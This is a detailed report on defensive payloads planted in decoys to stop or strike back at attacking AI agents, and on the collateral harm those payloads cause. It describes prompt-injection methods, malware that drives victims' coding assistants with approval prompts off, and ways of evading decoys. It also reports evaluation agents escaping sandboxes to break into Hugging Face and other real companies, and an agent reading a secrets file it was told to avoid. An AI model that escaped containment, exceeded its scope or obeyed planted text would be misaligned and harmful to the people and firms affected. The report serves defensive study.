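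In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), the router that directs traffic to a web application classifies each client as normal, suspect or confirmed as an attacker. A client becomes suspect if it sends something that resembles an attack or requests many missing pages in a short time. It is confirmed only if it uses a fake credential, opens a decoy page, or sends an attack to a part of the application that an AI planner has marked as risky. From then on, the router sends the client's requests to an isolated copy of the application.

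Waiting for confirmation gives the attacker time. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without the defence and in 5 of 40 with it. Roh and colleagues attribute the remaining risk to requests that arrive before the router confirms a client as an attacker. Confirmation takes only one visit to a decoy page. A harmless client confirmed by mistake stays on the fake copy of the application, because the router never moves anyone back. The researchers tell operators to expect some false positives and to keep a way of releasing people.

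In these experiments each client had its own connection point, so the router could always match a request to its client. A live system would have to identify clients by session or network address, and, as Ghifiardi points out, a response aimed at one address can affect everyone who shares it.

### Working out the expected harm

A trigger condition is only one of the things that determine how much collateral harm a payload does. For each kind of harmless reader k, let N be the number of agent sessions in some period, r the chance that a session meets the trigger and reads the payload, a the chance that the payload affects the agent, and s the severity of the result. The expected harm H is the sum over all kinds of reader:

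H = Σₖ Nₖ × rₖ × aₖ × sₖ

The sum has separate terms for developers' agents and testers' agents because they behave differently. It also includes any hostile session that runs on an uninvolved person's machine, since that person bears the damage.

Suppose 10,000 agent sessions reach a company's systems in a month, and one of them is hostile. The hostile session has a 90% chance of reading the decoy that carries the payload, and each harmless session has a 0.1% chance. On average, 0.9 hostile sessions and about 10 harmless ones read the payload. Only about 8% of the sessions that read it are hostile, even though a hostile session is 900 times as likely to read it as a harmless one.

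If a stricter trigger cuts the chance that a harmless session reads the decoy to 0.001%, the expected number of harmless readers falls to 0.1, and about 90% of readers are hostile. But if three of the 10,000 sessions are authorised security tests, the hostile share falls to about 24%. The tests behave like attacks, so each has the same 90% chance of reading the decoy, which adds 2.7 harmless readers. Tightening the trigger further would hardly help, because almost all the harmless readers are testers.

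To estimate the harm, suppose, again with invented figures, that the payload works on 90% of the agents that read it, that a halted session loses half an hour, and that replacing credentials and rebuilding a machine after a counterstrike takes 50 hours.

| Trigger and readers | Hostile readers | Harmless readers | Hostile share | Harm from a halt | Harm from a counterstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
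| 0.1% of harmless sessions read it | 0.9 | 10 | 8% | 4.5 hours | 450 hours |
| 0.001% read it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 3 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 0.001% read it, plus three authorised tests | 0.9 | 2.8 | 24% | 1.3 hours | 126 hours |

A payload that halts an agent does the same expected harm with a loose trigger as a counterstrike does with a trigger a hundred times stricter. A defender therefore can't judge a trigger without knowing its payload, because a trigger that is acceptable for text that ends a session may be reckless for text that gives the defender access to a laptop.

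The example is too favorable to the defender in two ways. It keeps the hostile agent's chance of reading the payload at 90% whatever the trigger, though a stricter trigger would miss some attackers. It also assumes an attack every month, but in a month without one, every agent that reads the payload is harmless.

However, harmless reads of the decoy are probably not spread evenly over the 10,000 sessions. A nightly job that reads every secret in the vault would hit the decoy 30 times a month. That would disrupt the job, but the company can find and fix it after the first alert, unless the payload has already done something irreversible.

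### How often harmless agents set off decoys

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report how often harmless AI agents trigger defensive payloads in normal work. Tracebit ran hundreds of attacks in its July and October studies but reported no false-trigger rate for either.

Roh and colleagues ran the largest test with harmless traffic, sending a benign crawler through the defended applications 117 times. The router never confirmed the crawler as an attacker but marked it as suspect twice, both times on an application whose broken links produced a burst of missing pages. Even if these were 117 independent visits, zero confirmations would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 2.5%, or 250 sessions in the hypothetical month. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take around 3,000 sessions without a false confirmation. Ruling out one above 0.001% would take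 around 300,000, which the company in the example would need two and a half years to collect.

The crawler is also a poor stand-in for a coding agent. It follows links within a site, and Roh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't represent logins, searches, uploads or programs that use the application's interface. An agent pursuing a goal might guess addresses or try a password it has found, which the crawler doesn't do.

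The less formal evidence suggests that harmless agents reach decoys fairly often. In July, Tracebit wrote in its research that an agent fixing a fault would probably read only the secret it needed. In a product announcement the same week, it wrote that engineers' coding agents "read everything they can reach, including canaries." The company had a reason to stress the problem in the announcement, which promoted a dashboard for managing those agents, and a reason to play it down in the research, which promoted context bombs. Tracebit's chief executive, Smith (2026), says in *AI Security Podcast* that approved agents are already tripping decoys at customers, but gives no figures.

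Roleke writes on a personal blog that coding agents also tend to read files containing passwords, even when the task doesn't involve them. *When Your Agent Looks Like an Attacker* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a week of data from the security company Sophos, in which ordinary coding agents set off rules meant to catch credential theft on Windows machines. Sophos counted machines, not events, so its data don't give a rate per session, and its rules detect suspicious behaviour in general, not contact with decoys.

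### Aiming the text at other companies' models

Defenders can spare harmless agents in several ways, each of which lowers a different factor in the formula. Tracebit suggests aiming the payload at models the company doesn't use, which lowers *a*, the chance that a harmless reader is affected.

Tracebit's results leave few texts that would stop an intruder's agents without also stopping the defender's own. The same texts about dangerous biology stopped both Opus and Gemini, so a company using Opus can't plant them against Gemini. It could still plant the texts about Chinese politics, but those presumably wouldn't stop an intruder running Claude Code, which Anthropic reports some attackers use.

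The agents that a payload stops can also change over time. Tracebit maintains a changing set of texts because guardrails vary between models and between versions of the same model. A text that had no effect on a company's agents in July might stop them after an upgrade in October, and the company may learn this only when the agents halt. Contractors and customers also bring agents that the company never planned for. An employee using a Chinese model without permission would lose the session too, though some security teams might accept that.

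### Putting decoys where harmless agents don't go

Good placement lowers r, the chance that a benign agent reads the payload. The Mantis login page, for example, can sit at an unadvertised address with a name that attackers' guessing tools try by default. Customers follow links, so they shouldn't come across it.

An attacker may not come across a decoy either. In Ghifiardi's first study, an agent running on a small model with 9.7 billion parameters faced a service with a real leaked key and several decoys nearby. It ignored the decoys, took the real key and copied the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran this test only once for each of two kinds of decoy, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. When Ghifiardi put a fake key where the real one had been, a different small model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. Ghifiardi concludes that a trap has to be on the attacker's path,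 not just near it. But a debug page is also on the path of any developer's agent debugging the service.

Tracebit's evidence supports placing decoys off the ordinary path. In 951 attack runs on AWS, it found that 95.9% of the agents that gained administrator access had touched a decoy before their first critical action, typically within two minutes. Its agents were more capable than Ghifiardi's and had to search for a way in, whereas Ghifiardi's had a working key almost immediately. Decoys off the path probably catch intruders who have to explore but miss those who already have what they need.

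Sometimes the safest choice is to use no decoy. Ghifiardi compared the fake key with removing the debug page, and each cut successful thefts from 20 in 20 sessions to none. The decoy also identified the attacking client, which removing the page could not do. If a defender only wants to stop the theft, removing the page works equally well and leaves nothing that could affect a harmless agent.

### Listing approved agents

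Tracebit sells a third approach under the name AI Posture. The customer lists the coding agents it has approved, with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the options at launch. Tracebit then tags alerts that involve AI activity to show whether the agent was approved, and teaches the approved agents to avoid decoys. Tracebit says that otherwise an organisation's own agents will eventually trip a decoy and produce alerts that are only noise.

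The tag helps the security team but doesn't protect the agent. A context bomb is a fixed value in the vault, and reading it triggers the alert. By the time the team sees that the reader was an approved agent, the agent has already stopped. Protection therefore depends on the agent learning to avoid the decoys.

An agent may not follow written instructions to avoid decoys. A developer's blog, eve.gd (2026), describes a colleague whose instruction file specifically told Claude not to read the project's secrets file. Claude read it anyway. A block enforced by the software around the model is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model following instructions. With either method, the defender has to describe the decoys to the agent, and an intruder who finds that description on a laptop learns which secrets are safe to open.

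Teaching an agent about decoys may also make it worse at its job. Tracebit found that just warning attacking agents of possible deception cut their rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. This helps defenders, but the same caution could lead a maintenance agent to avoid real secrets that look too convenient.

The list is weakest against an attacker who uses an approved agent. Tracebit's announcement mentions an espionage campaign in which Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Even if the list distinguishes the company's copy of Claude Code from the attacker's, the attacker can use the company's copy. Docker describes malware that looked for a coding agent the victim had already installed and signed in to, then used it to find secrets with its approval prompts switched off. An agent started this way may well load the victim's settings, including the advice to avoid decoys. That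 advice, meant to protect the victim's own work, would then let the attacker get past the decoys without triggering an alert or receiving a payload.

An attacker who can't use an approved agent may be able to imitate one. Programs usually send a name when they connect to a service, and anyone can change the name their program sends. If the tag relies on that name, the attacker only needs to send the name of an approved agent.

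### Checking an agent's identity

An agent's signature is harder to fake than its name. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal that internet engineers began to standardise in 2025, an agent's operator publishes a public key and the agent signs each web request with the matching private key. A website can then verify who operates the agent and withhold a payload from operators it trusts. The published experiments on defensive payloads don't use Web Bot Auth.

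Checking signatures would work only for payloads that a server sends on request, because a text file on a shared drive can't check a signature before somebody reads it. Most harmless agents will probably be unsigned for some time, so a missing signature would not be evidence of hostility. A signature also identifies the operator but not the purpose, so if a criminal and a customer both rent a browsing agent from the same company, their requests carry equally valid signatures.

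Signed identities only partly help a defender decide who receives a payload. AWS requires callers to sign their requests with a secret key, so the vault can identify the account asking for a secret, but an intruder with a stolen key signs as its owner. Ghifiardi's agents also carried signed identities, so blocking one client didn't affect the others, but the gateway still blocked the legitimate agent that used the planted key.

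A defender can instead infer what kind of agent is visiting from its behaviour. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that make an agent supply revealing information, such as its model's name or a written record of a change, before it can get what it wants. From the replies, their system picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time, and the right harness (the software that runs the model) out of four candidates in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the stated names became useless, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the models.

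Suppose the company in the earlier example uses a single model and withholds the payload from any reader that appears to be running it. If the check is 90% accurate, the number of harmless readers who receive the payload under the loose trigger falls from 10 to one. An intruder on a different model would still usually receive it, so the hostile share of recipients would rise from 8% to about 45%. That estimate is optimistic, because a single read of a secret gives the defender far less evidence about the reader's model than a conversation with a specially built decoy. If the intruder uses the same model as the company, the check also withholds the payload from the intruder 90% of the time, and the hostile share stays at 8%.

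## Hijacked machines, stolen accounts and victims' own agents

A stricter trigger condition protects developers and other harmless users, but not someone whose computer or account an attacker is using. The attacker's session is hostile, so a well-chosen trigger delivers the payload to it as intended.

The company in the earlier example faces one hostile session a month. If one in five of those sessions ran its commands on a hijacked machine (an invented figure), a counterstrike that reached 90% of hostile sessions and worked on 90% of those would open a stranger's machine about twice a year. At 50 hours of repair each time, that averages about 8 hours a month, compared with the 4.5 hours that harmless readers lose under the strict trigger. Tightening the trigger again would reduce the 8 hours only by letting some attackers through.

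Pasquini and colleagues exclude this case by assuming only two parties, so that the counterstrike compromises "the attacker's system hosting the LLM-agent". That assumption held in their tests, where each agent had its own virtual machine.

Outside a laboratory, the parts of an agent can run on different computers and belong to different people. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, and the harness may run on a laptop or a rented server. The tools may act on that same computer or on another that the attacker controls remotely. An injected command runs where the tools run, so a counterstrike exposes whatever that machine can read. The provider bills whoever owns the account that calls the model.

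| Arrangement | Where the injected command runs | Who pays for the model | Whose data a counterstrike exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked device only forwards traffic | The attacker's machine | The attacker | The attacker's |
| The agent's tools run on a hijacked machine | The hijacked machine | Usually the attacker | The machine owner's |
| The attacker drives an assistant the victim has installed | The victim's computer | The victim | The victim's, including accounts the computer is signed in to |
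| The attacker calls the model with a stolen key | Wherever the tools run | The key's owner | That of whoever owns the machine running the tools |

Police and security companies have documented attackers hijacking machines to use as relays, misusing victims' own AI assistants and stealing access to models. Their reports mention no defensive payloads, and Pasquini and colleagues tested their counterattacks only on machines they had set up themselves. The claim that payloads can harm the owners of hijacked machines, assistants and accounts is therefore inferred from known attacker practice and the effects of payloads in experiments.

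### Routers that only forward traffic

An attacker who connects directly to a target reveals an address that the target can block and the police can trace, so many attackers route their traffic through other people's devices. According to the NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), a joint advisory with agencies from nine other countries, most hacking groups linked to China now use such networks. The attacker connects to an entry point, often a rented server. The traffic then passes through several hijacked devices and leaves from one that is usually in the same region as the target. Most of the devices are home and small-office routers. One network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

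Criminals can rent something similar, called a residential proxy, and choose an address by country, state or even city. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) lists how household devices end up in these services. Some owners are paid to share their connection, some install a free app without reading its terms, and some buy a device that is already infected. The FBI warns that the device's owner then appears responsible for the criminal's activity. In March 2026 the FBI and European police forces shut down one service, SocksEscort. The FBI estimates in *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) that the service had sold access to about 369,000 devices since 2020.

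These routers relay the decoy's reply without interpreting it, so a payload in the reply doesn't affect them. The text enters the model's input on the attacker's side, and any injected command runs there too. Mantis's assumption therefore holds here, and the command can't reach the householder's files.

The defender may not be able to tell that the attacker is using a relay, though. If the attacker sends all of a machine's traffic through the relay, a reverse shell on that machine will appear to come from the householder's router. If only the scanning tools use the relay, the shell will connect directly, from a different address. Neither address proves whose machine the shell is on. In June 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig (2026) recorded an AI attack tool whose first session came from an address registered to a home and small-business internet provider in Hyderabad. That address might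 have been the attacker's own connection or a hijacked router.

A defender who attacks the address in the decoy's log, instead of waiting for the agent to run a command, would hit the router. Blocking the address can also cut off the household, and the NCSC notes that legitimate customers use some of these networks too.

Some tarpits could burden the householder who owns the relay. Mantis's endless directories would add almost no traffic, since a listing of 1,000 directories is about 65 kilobytes. But Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender who cares more about bandwidth than about model costs could trick the agent into scanning large numbers of fictitious machines. If the relay carries that scan, the householder's internet provider would see a customer who appears to be attacking other networks.

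### Agents that work from a hijacked machine

Besides forwarding traffic, the malware behind SocksEscort could open a remote shell on the router and download and run other programs. An attacker could therefore go from relaying traffic through a router to running commands on it without changing anything the target can see from outside.

An attacker can install an agent's harness on a hijacked machine and let it call a model over the internet, or keep the harness elsewhere and send each command to the hijacked machine through a remote connection. In both cases the injected command runs on the hijacked machine and puts its owner at risk. If the agent also has a shell on the attacker's own computer, the outcome depends on which shell it uses to run the injected command.

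The closest documented case, from May 2026, is an intrusion that Sysdig investigated, in which an agent did the work after the initial break-in (Alger 2026, in *Security* magazine). The attacker exploited a vulnerable marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code in a browser, and collected Amazon cloud credentials from the machine it ran on. The agent used them to explore the cloud account and found a key in its secrets store. It used the key to enter a jump server, a machine staff go through to reach internal systems, and copied the contents of a database behind it. Sysdig says it saw the agent's commands but not its reasoning, because the model ran somewhere Sysdig couldn't observe.

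In Alger's account, an agent worked through a chain of hijacked machines and read a secrets store, which is where Tracebit plants its decoys. The machines appear to have belonged to a single victim, so the case does not show an agent using one organisation's computer to attack another. If the store had held a counterstrike command that opened a shell for the defender, the agent might have run it on the notebook machine. The defender would then have gained a shell on their own computer, which is useless but harmless. If a supplier had owned the notebook machine, the defender would have broken into the supplier's computer.

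Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender could move from the opened machine into the network behind it. This could make matters worse, because the defender would be entering the network of a company that has already suffered one break-in. The FBI warns that criminals who control a router can move from it to the computers behind it, and a defender with a shell on the router would have the same access. The owner's investigators would later find two outside parties in the logs and have to work out what each had done.

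An intrusion can take a lot of work to clean up even when the intruder steals very little. In March 2026 an attacker got into a cloud server belonging to a researcher at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and stole one key for publicly available models. METR revoked all of the researcher's access, copied and shut down the server, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also had outside consultants check that the damage went no further. An organisation that discovered a reverse shell on its machine would have to do much the same, even if a defender had opened it.

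A payload that wastes resources can also harm the machine's owner without giving anyone access. Pasquini and colleagues propose keeping an agent busy by having it crack the hashes (scrambled versions) of random passwords, which uses processor time. If the agent does this on a hijacked server, other services on the server would slow down, or a cloud provider would charge the owner for the extra capacity.

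### Assistants that the victim had already installed

Attackers can sometimes use an agent that the victim already has. On 26 August 2025, attackers began publishing malicious versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. Kurmi (2025) describes the attack in *s1ngularity*, written for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection against such compromises. People download Nx about four million times a week from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The attackers used a stolen token to publish eight malicious versions there, which npm removed a little over four hours after the first appeared.

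Except on Windows, installing a malicious version ran a hidden script that collected access tokens for GitHub and npm. The script then looked for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q, three AI assistants that run from the command line. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission requests turned off and prompted it to search the computer for sensitive files. The script published what it collected in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) also records. Some victims hadn't chosen to install the new version. An Nx extension for a popular code editor fetched it automatically to check the version number.

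*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, another security vendor, measured how well this worked. The attack publicly exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, and Wiz collected data on over 1,000 of them. About half had at least one of the assistants installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to its working folder blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. The assistants helped to steal data in under a quarter of cases. Their searches contributed to the theft of over 20,000 files, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The script's direct theft of tokens did much more damage.

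In this arrangement, a defensive payload's injected command would run on the victim's computer and use the victim's assistant subscription, and any data it exposed would be the victim's. The malware had also turned off the approval requests that, in normal use, might have let a developer refuse a suspicious command.

The Nx malware would probably have avoided most such payloads. Wiz published three versions of the malware's instructions to the assistants, and all three asked for file paths, not file contents. Two told the assistant not to open the files, although one allowed a brief check that a file was plain text. A context bomb inside a decoy password file would rarely have reached the model, though one in the file's name would have. An ordinary decoy credential might have worked better, because it raises an alert when the thief tries to use it, however the thief found it.

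Payloads would matter more if the attacker sent the assistant beyond the laptop, for instance into the employer's secrets store or another company's server. A payload that halted the assistant in the employer's store would help the victim by ending the theft. If the other company's payload struck back, it would add a second intruder to a laptop that malware already controlled.

### Stolen access to models

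Many programs call a commercial model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the account owner's expense. Security companies call this theft LLMjacking or token jacking.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a grey market in which sellers run "transfer stations" that pass customers' requests on to the official providers for a fraction of the official price. Many can charge so little only because they use stolen keys, which thieves gather from careless file storage, public code and malicious software packages. Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves found an exposed key, connected it to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the owner stopped them. It says owners have very little chance of getting the money back.

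Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect keys, but victims report losses on a similar scale. The thief who took METR's key used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. METR had received the credits free, so it lost no cash. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico who did have to pay. In February 2026 somebody used their Google key for two days and raised their monthly bill from about $180 to $82,000. The team said Google had offered no reduction.

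Pasquini and colleagues expect tarpits to hurt attackers most when the agent uses a paid model from a commercial provider, but those are the models whose keys are worth stealing. An intruder with a stolen key pays nothing, and so has no financial reason to pull the agent out of the tarpit. An intruder who buys access from a transfer station pays the discounted price, while the key's owner pays the full one.

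#### What a tarpit would cost the key's owner

The cost depends on how much text the agent sends to the model on each turn. Suppose the agent sends *B* tokens of instructions and notes each time, the tarpit's directory listings are *L* tokens long, and the harness includes the *k* most recent listings in every prompt. Over *n* rounds, where *n* is at least *k*, the number of input tokens is

nB + L × [k(k + 1)/2 + k(n − k)]

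The first part of the bracket covers the opening rounds, when the prompt is still filling up with listings, and the second covers the rest.

A line in one of Mantis's fake listings is roughly 30 tokens, so a listing of 1,000 directories is about 30,000. If *B* is 10,000 tokens and every prompt includes the last five listings, a run of 30 rounds, the limit in the Mantis experiments, uses 4.5 million input tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million, the owner of the key pays $22.50. An agent that truncates its prompts to 20,000 tokens would use 600,000 tokens and cost $3.

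| Rounds in the tarpit | Input tokens, last five listings kept | Cost at $5 per million | Cost if prompts stop at 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.5 million | $22.50 | $3 |
| 1,000 | 159.7 million | About $800 | $100 |

At 30 seconds a round, 1,000 rounds take a little over eight hours, so one agent left running overnight would cost $800. The estimate excludes the text the model writes, which would raise it, and any discount for text repeated between requests, which would lower it. The estimate for 30 rounds is close to the roughly $16 extra per run that Tracebit measured with Astra.

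For the three developers in Mexico, $800 would be more than four months of normal spending, but it is still small compared with the theft itself. METR's thief used credits worth nearly $29,000 a day, so one trapped agent would have added less than 3%. It might have added nothing, since METR's account was hitting its provider's rate limits during the theft. When a key is already at its limit, each request the tarpit causes replaces one the thief would have made. The added cost is largest when the key has no limit and the thief is using it lightly.

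METR's experience also suggests that the owner might not notice. Its staff were used to running huge evaluations and receiving odd error messages, and it could not set a spending limit on that key. A few hundred dollars in charges from a tarpit would have gone unnoticed amid that activity.

The attack tool that Sysdig recorded in June used a model server without permission to do its reasoning. A tarpit aimed at this tool would have used up the server's computing time, so its owner, or anyone else relying on the server, would have faced slower answers rather than a larger bill.

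### What a halting payload avoids

A payload that only stops the agent removes the most serious of these harms. It gives the defender no access to anyone's machine, so the owner of a hijacked server or laptop doesn't have to deal with a second intruder. It also ends the session's use of a stolen key. If the intruder starts again, each new attempt costs the key's owner a little, but far less than a tarpit that keeps the agent running all night.

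The provider, however, attributes whatever the agent reads to the account that pays. When a text about dangerous biology triggers the provider's classifiers, the blocked request is recorded under the key's owner, or the developer whose assistant the malware was driving. An intruder who restarts the agent in the same place could cause a series of these blocks, and if the provider counts them against the account, it may flag or suspend the account. A suspension would help an owner who hasn't noticed the theft, as it would have helped METR during those three weeks, but if a company's product depends on the same key, it would stop the service for every customer. Tracebit's forged instruction to stop would be less likely to trigger the classifiers, because it doesn't mention a forbidden subject.

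If the agent stops halfway through a change to a hijacked machine, the owner has to finish or reverse the change without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

Halting the agent also doesn't remove the intruder, who still holds the machine or the key. Owners often don't know about the intrusion. After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data had leaked, and the vast majority said they hadn't known about it. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them. A defender whose decoy has recorded an IP address can pass it to the internet provider or a national cyber agency, which may be able to identify and warn the owner.

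## Authorised testers, security scanners and evaluation agents

Penetration testers are the hardest group to protect from the payload, because their clients pay them to behave like intruders. A trigger based on behaviour cannot distinguish a tester's agent from a criminal's, so in the earlier example three authorised tests a month accounted for most of the payload's readers, even under a strict trigger.

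Tracebit's July study in effect tried its payloads on testers, since every agent was told to act as a red teamer. The exemption Anthropic had granted for Opus did not protect that model. Tracebit's assurance that a harmless agent needs only one secret doesn't apply to a tester's agent, which reads all the secrets. No run completed an attack path without triggering the decoy, so a tester who finds a way in will probably also find the payload.

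Asking an agent what it is doing doesn't establish whether its work is authorised, because the agent may have been lied to. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* describes hackers who told Anthropic's Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was carrying out defensive tests. Tracebit's researchers truthfully told their agents something similar.

### What the tester and the client lose

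Defensive planted text can make a security test report misleadingly favourable. In Tracebit's July runs, agents completed an average of 1.53 attack paths without the planted text and 0.16 with it, although all ten paths were open in both accounts. A client who saw only the second result would think the account was well protected. An intruder using a model the text doesn't affect, or typing the commands by hand, could still use any of the ten paths.

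Whether the client gets this false comfort depends on whether the tester notices the halt. A single agent that stops mid-session is easy to notice. But a firm that sends fifty agents to different parts of a network and collects their findings automatically may record a halted agent as one that found nothing. The effect of the fake report in Tracebit's October study would be even harder to notice.

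A halt also costs money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm charges £6,000 for a five-day test, and its staff spend an extra day finding out why the agent stopped and repeating the lost work. At that rate the day costs £1,200, which the firm either absorbs or charges to the client whose decoy stopped the agent.

The tester's account with the model provider is also at risk. Security firms need exemptions from the provider's guardrails, and these can be narrow. Tracebit's covers only Opus, and Anthropic's guardrails prevented the firm from testing the more capable Fable. If an account with permission for hacking repeatedly trips the guardrails on dangerous biology, the provider might well review that permission. If the provider revoked it, the firm would lose the model for all its clients. No published case shows this happening, but it follows from how providers attribute blocked requests.

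A counterstrike does the most damage because a tester's laptop can hold other clients' network maps, working passwords and lists of unfixed flaws. One client's decoy could therefore expose several companies that have never dealt with that client. The tester would have to warn all of them, and changing the passwords would not make the lists of flaws secret again.

### When stopping the tester is a fair result

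A defender can reply that the client hired the tester to find out what an attacker would run into, including the payload, so a halted agent is a valid finding.

The reply holds if the client bought a simulated attack on its defences as a whole and the tester recognises and reports the payload. Even then, the finding covers only one model. Others may ignore the text, as Qwen did, so a report that the decoy "stopped the attack" would overstate the result. A tester who continues with a second model, or by hand, can tell the client that the payload works on some agents and what lies behind the decoy.

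If the client wanted a list of vulnerabilities, a testing agent's reply fails when a defensive prompt injection has stopped the agent before it could check the system.

Consent also fails to justify a counterstrike, because a client and a tester can agree to one between themselves but not on behalf of the tester's other clients. A client who wants to know whether a tester's agent obeys text it finds on a target can check harmlessly by planting an instruction that only makes the agent visit a web address the client monitors. A visit shows that the agent would also have followed a harmful instruction.

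### Testing tools that obey their targets

The best evidence that testers' agents obey such text comes from *Cybersecurity AI*, a 2025 paper by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics and Per Mannermaa Rynning of Oracle. They studied CAI, an open framework for building agents that look for vulnerabilities. Rynning had discovered the weakness and reported it to the project.

The researchers ran a simple web server, planted text on its page and told CAI to analyse the server. CAI already labelled downloaded text as data, but the researchers found that the model took the label as a sign that the text was trustworthy. The text presented an encoded command as evidence of a security flaw. The agent, whose job was to find and exploit flaws, reported that it had found one, decoded the command and prepared to run it. In the run the paper describes step by step, the researchers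 intervened just before the command would have opened a shell for whoever controlled the server.

The 14 variants fell into seven categories, which differed mainly in how they disguised the command. The researchers tried each variant ten times, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91%) succeeded. The most direct approach worked every time, and a command inside a code comment worked in 7 of 10 attempts. The paper's headline figure is 100% because every variant worked at least once. A successful attack took about 20 seconds on average.

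One variant needed no shell and led the agent to send its environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) to the server. These included an API key. One of the variables suggests that the agent was already running in a container, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach on the rest of the machine. The container did not protect the key because the key was inside it. A tester who relies on isolation therefore also has to keep other clients' secrets out of the isolated environment.

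After these attacks, the developers gave CAI four layers of protection:

- CAI can run every command inside a disposable container.
- A filter checks downloaded pages for known injection patterns before the model reads them.
- CAI refuses to write scripts that decode and run concealed commands.
- Further checks, some of which use a language model, look at what goes into the agent and what it tries to do.

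With all four in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded. Even for these 14 variants, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. The result is much weaker evidence about new variants, because the developers wrote the filters after seeing the attacks. The researchers call the defence fragile and expect each new model or design to make new bypasses possible.

The layers also mainly detect commands, and a context bomb or a false report contains none. A tester with all four layers would be much safer from a counterstrike, but about as likely as before to be halted or to reach a wrong conclusion.

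Later work suggests that testers' tools need their own protections. In their survey, *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, T Y and Nath (2026) argue that the usual guardrails suit chatbots, which have human supervision, short exchanges, trustworthy input and text-only output. A testing agent works for a long time with little supervision, reads material that its target controls and turns its output into commands.

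Systems that split the work among several agents have another weakness, because planted text that one agent reads while scouting can reach the others through shared memory. According to T Y and Nath, the original version of PentestGPT requires a person to approve each action. That check would catch many counterstrikes, but it loses much of the speed that firms use agents for.

### Agents that scan for the defence

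A company's own security agents also routinely read hostile material. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* showed in 2026 that coding agents searching for vulnerabilities can be compromised by what they scan.

Defensive payloads give these agents more to read. An agent that looks for passwords left in files or vaults has a reason to open every one, including decoys. Placing decoys away from ordinary work doesn't protect the agent, because its job is to search places that ordinary work doesn't involve.

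Agents that investigate a break-in face a related problem. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its security team wanted commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the guardrails couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

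If the intruder had read a context bomb, that log would have contained a copy, which could have halted the investigator's agent even though it was meant for the intruder's. An investigator who knows about the bomb can delete it from the log first. That is harder if the defender encoded it to avoid alarming staff, or if the log comes from another company.

### Evaluation agents that reached real systems

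The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of agents that OpenAI was testing. AI companies and government bodies give models hacking exercises to find out how dangerous they are, and often switch off some safeguards to measure their full ability. In the summer of 2026, three of these organisations reported that agents in such exercises had acted against real people or companies. None of the operators had intended this, and none were criminals or hired testers.

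OpenAI described its incident in a technical report in August. It was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material for the exercise, including solutions, and went to get it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

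One of the agents took over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The customer's application was open to the public without a login. The agents also stored tools and stolen credentials in a user's account on another service, and that user's credential was already exposed online. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which Hugging Face describes the Modal customer's container as the launchpad for the whole campaign.

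When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had told the police but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's research systems led its staff to the exercise, and the following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the stolen account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the stolen account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies identified the operator by comparing records, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines.

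That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside partner, had provided the exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the companies.

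In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of them was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

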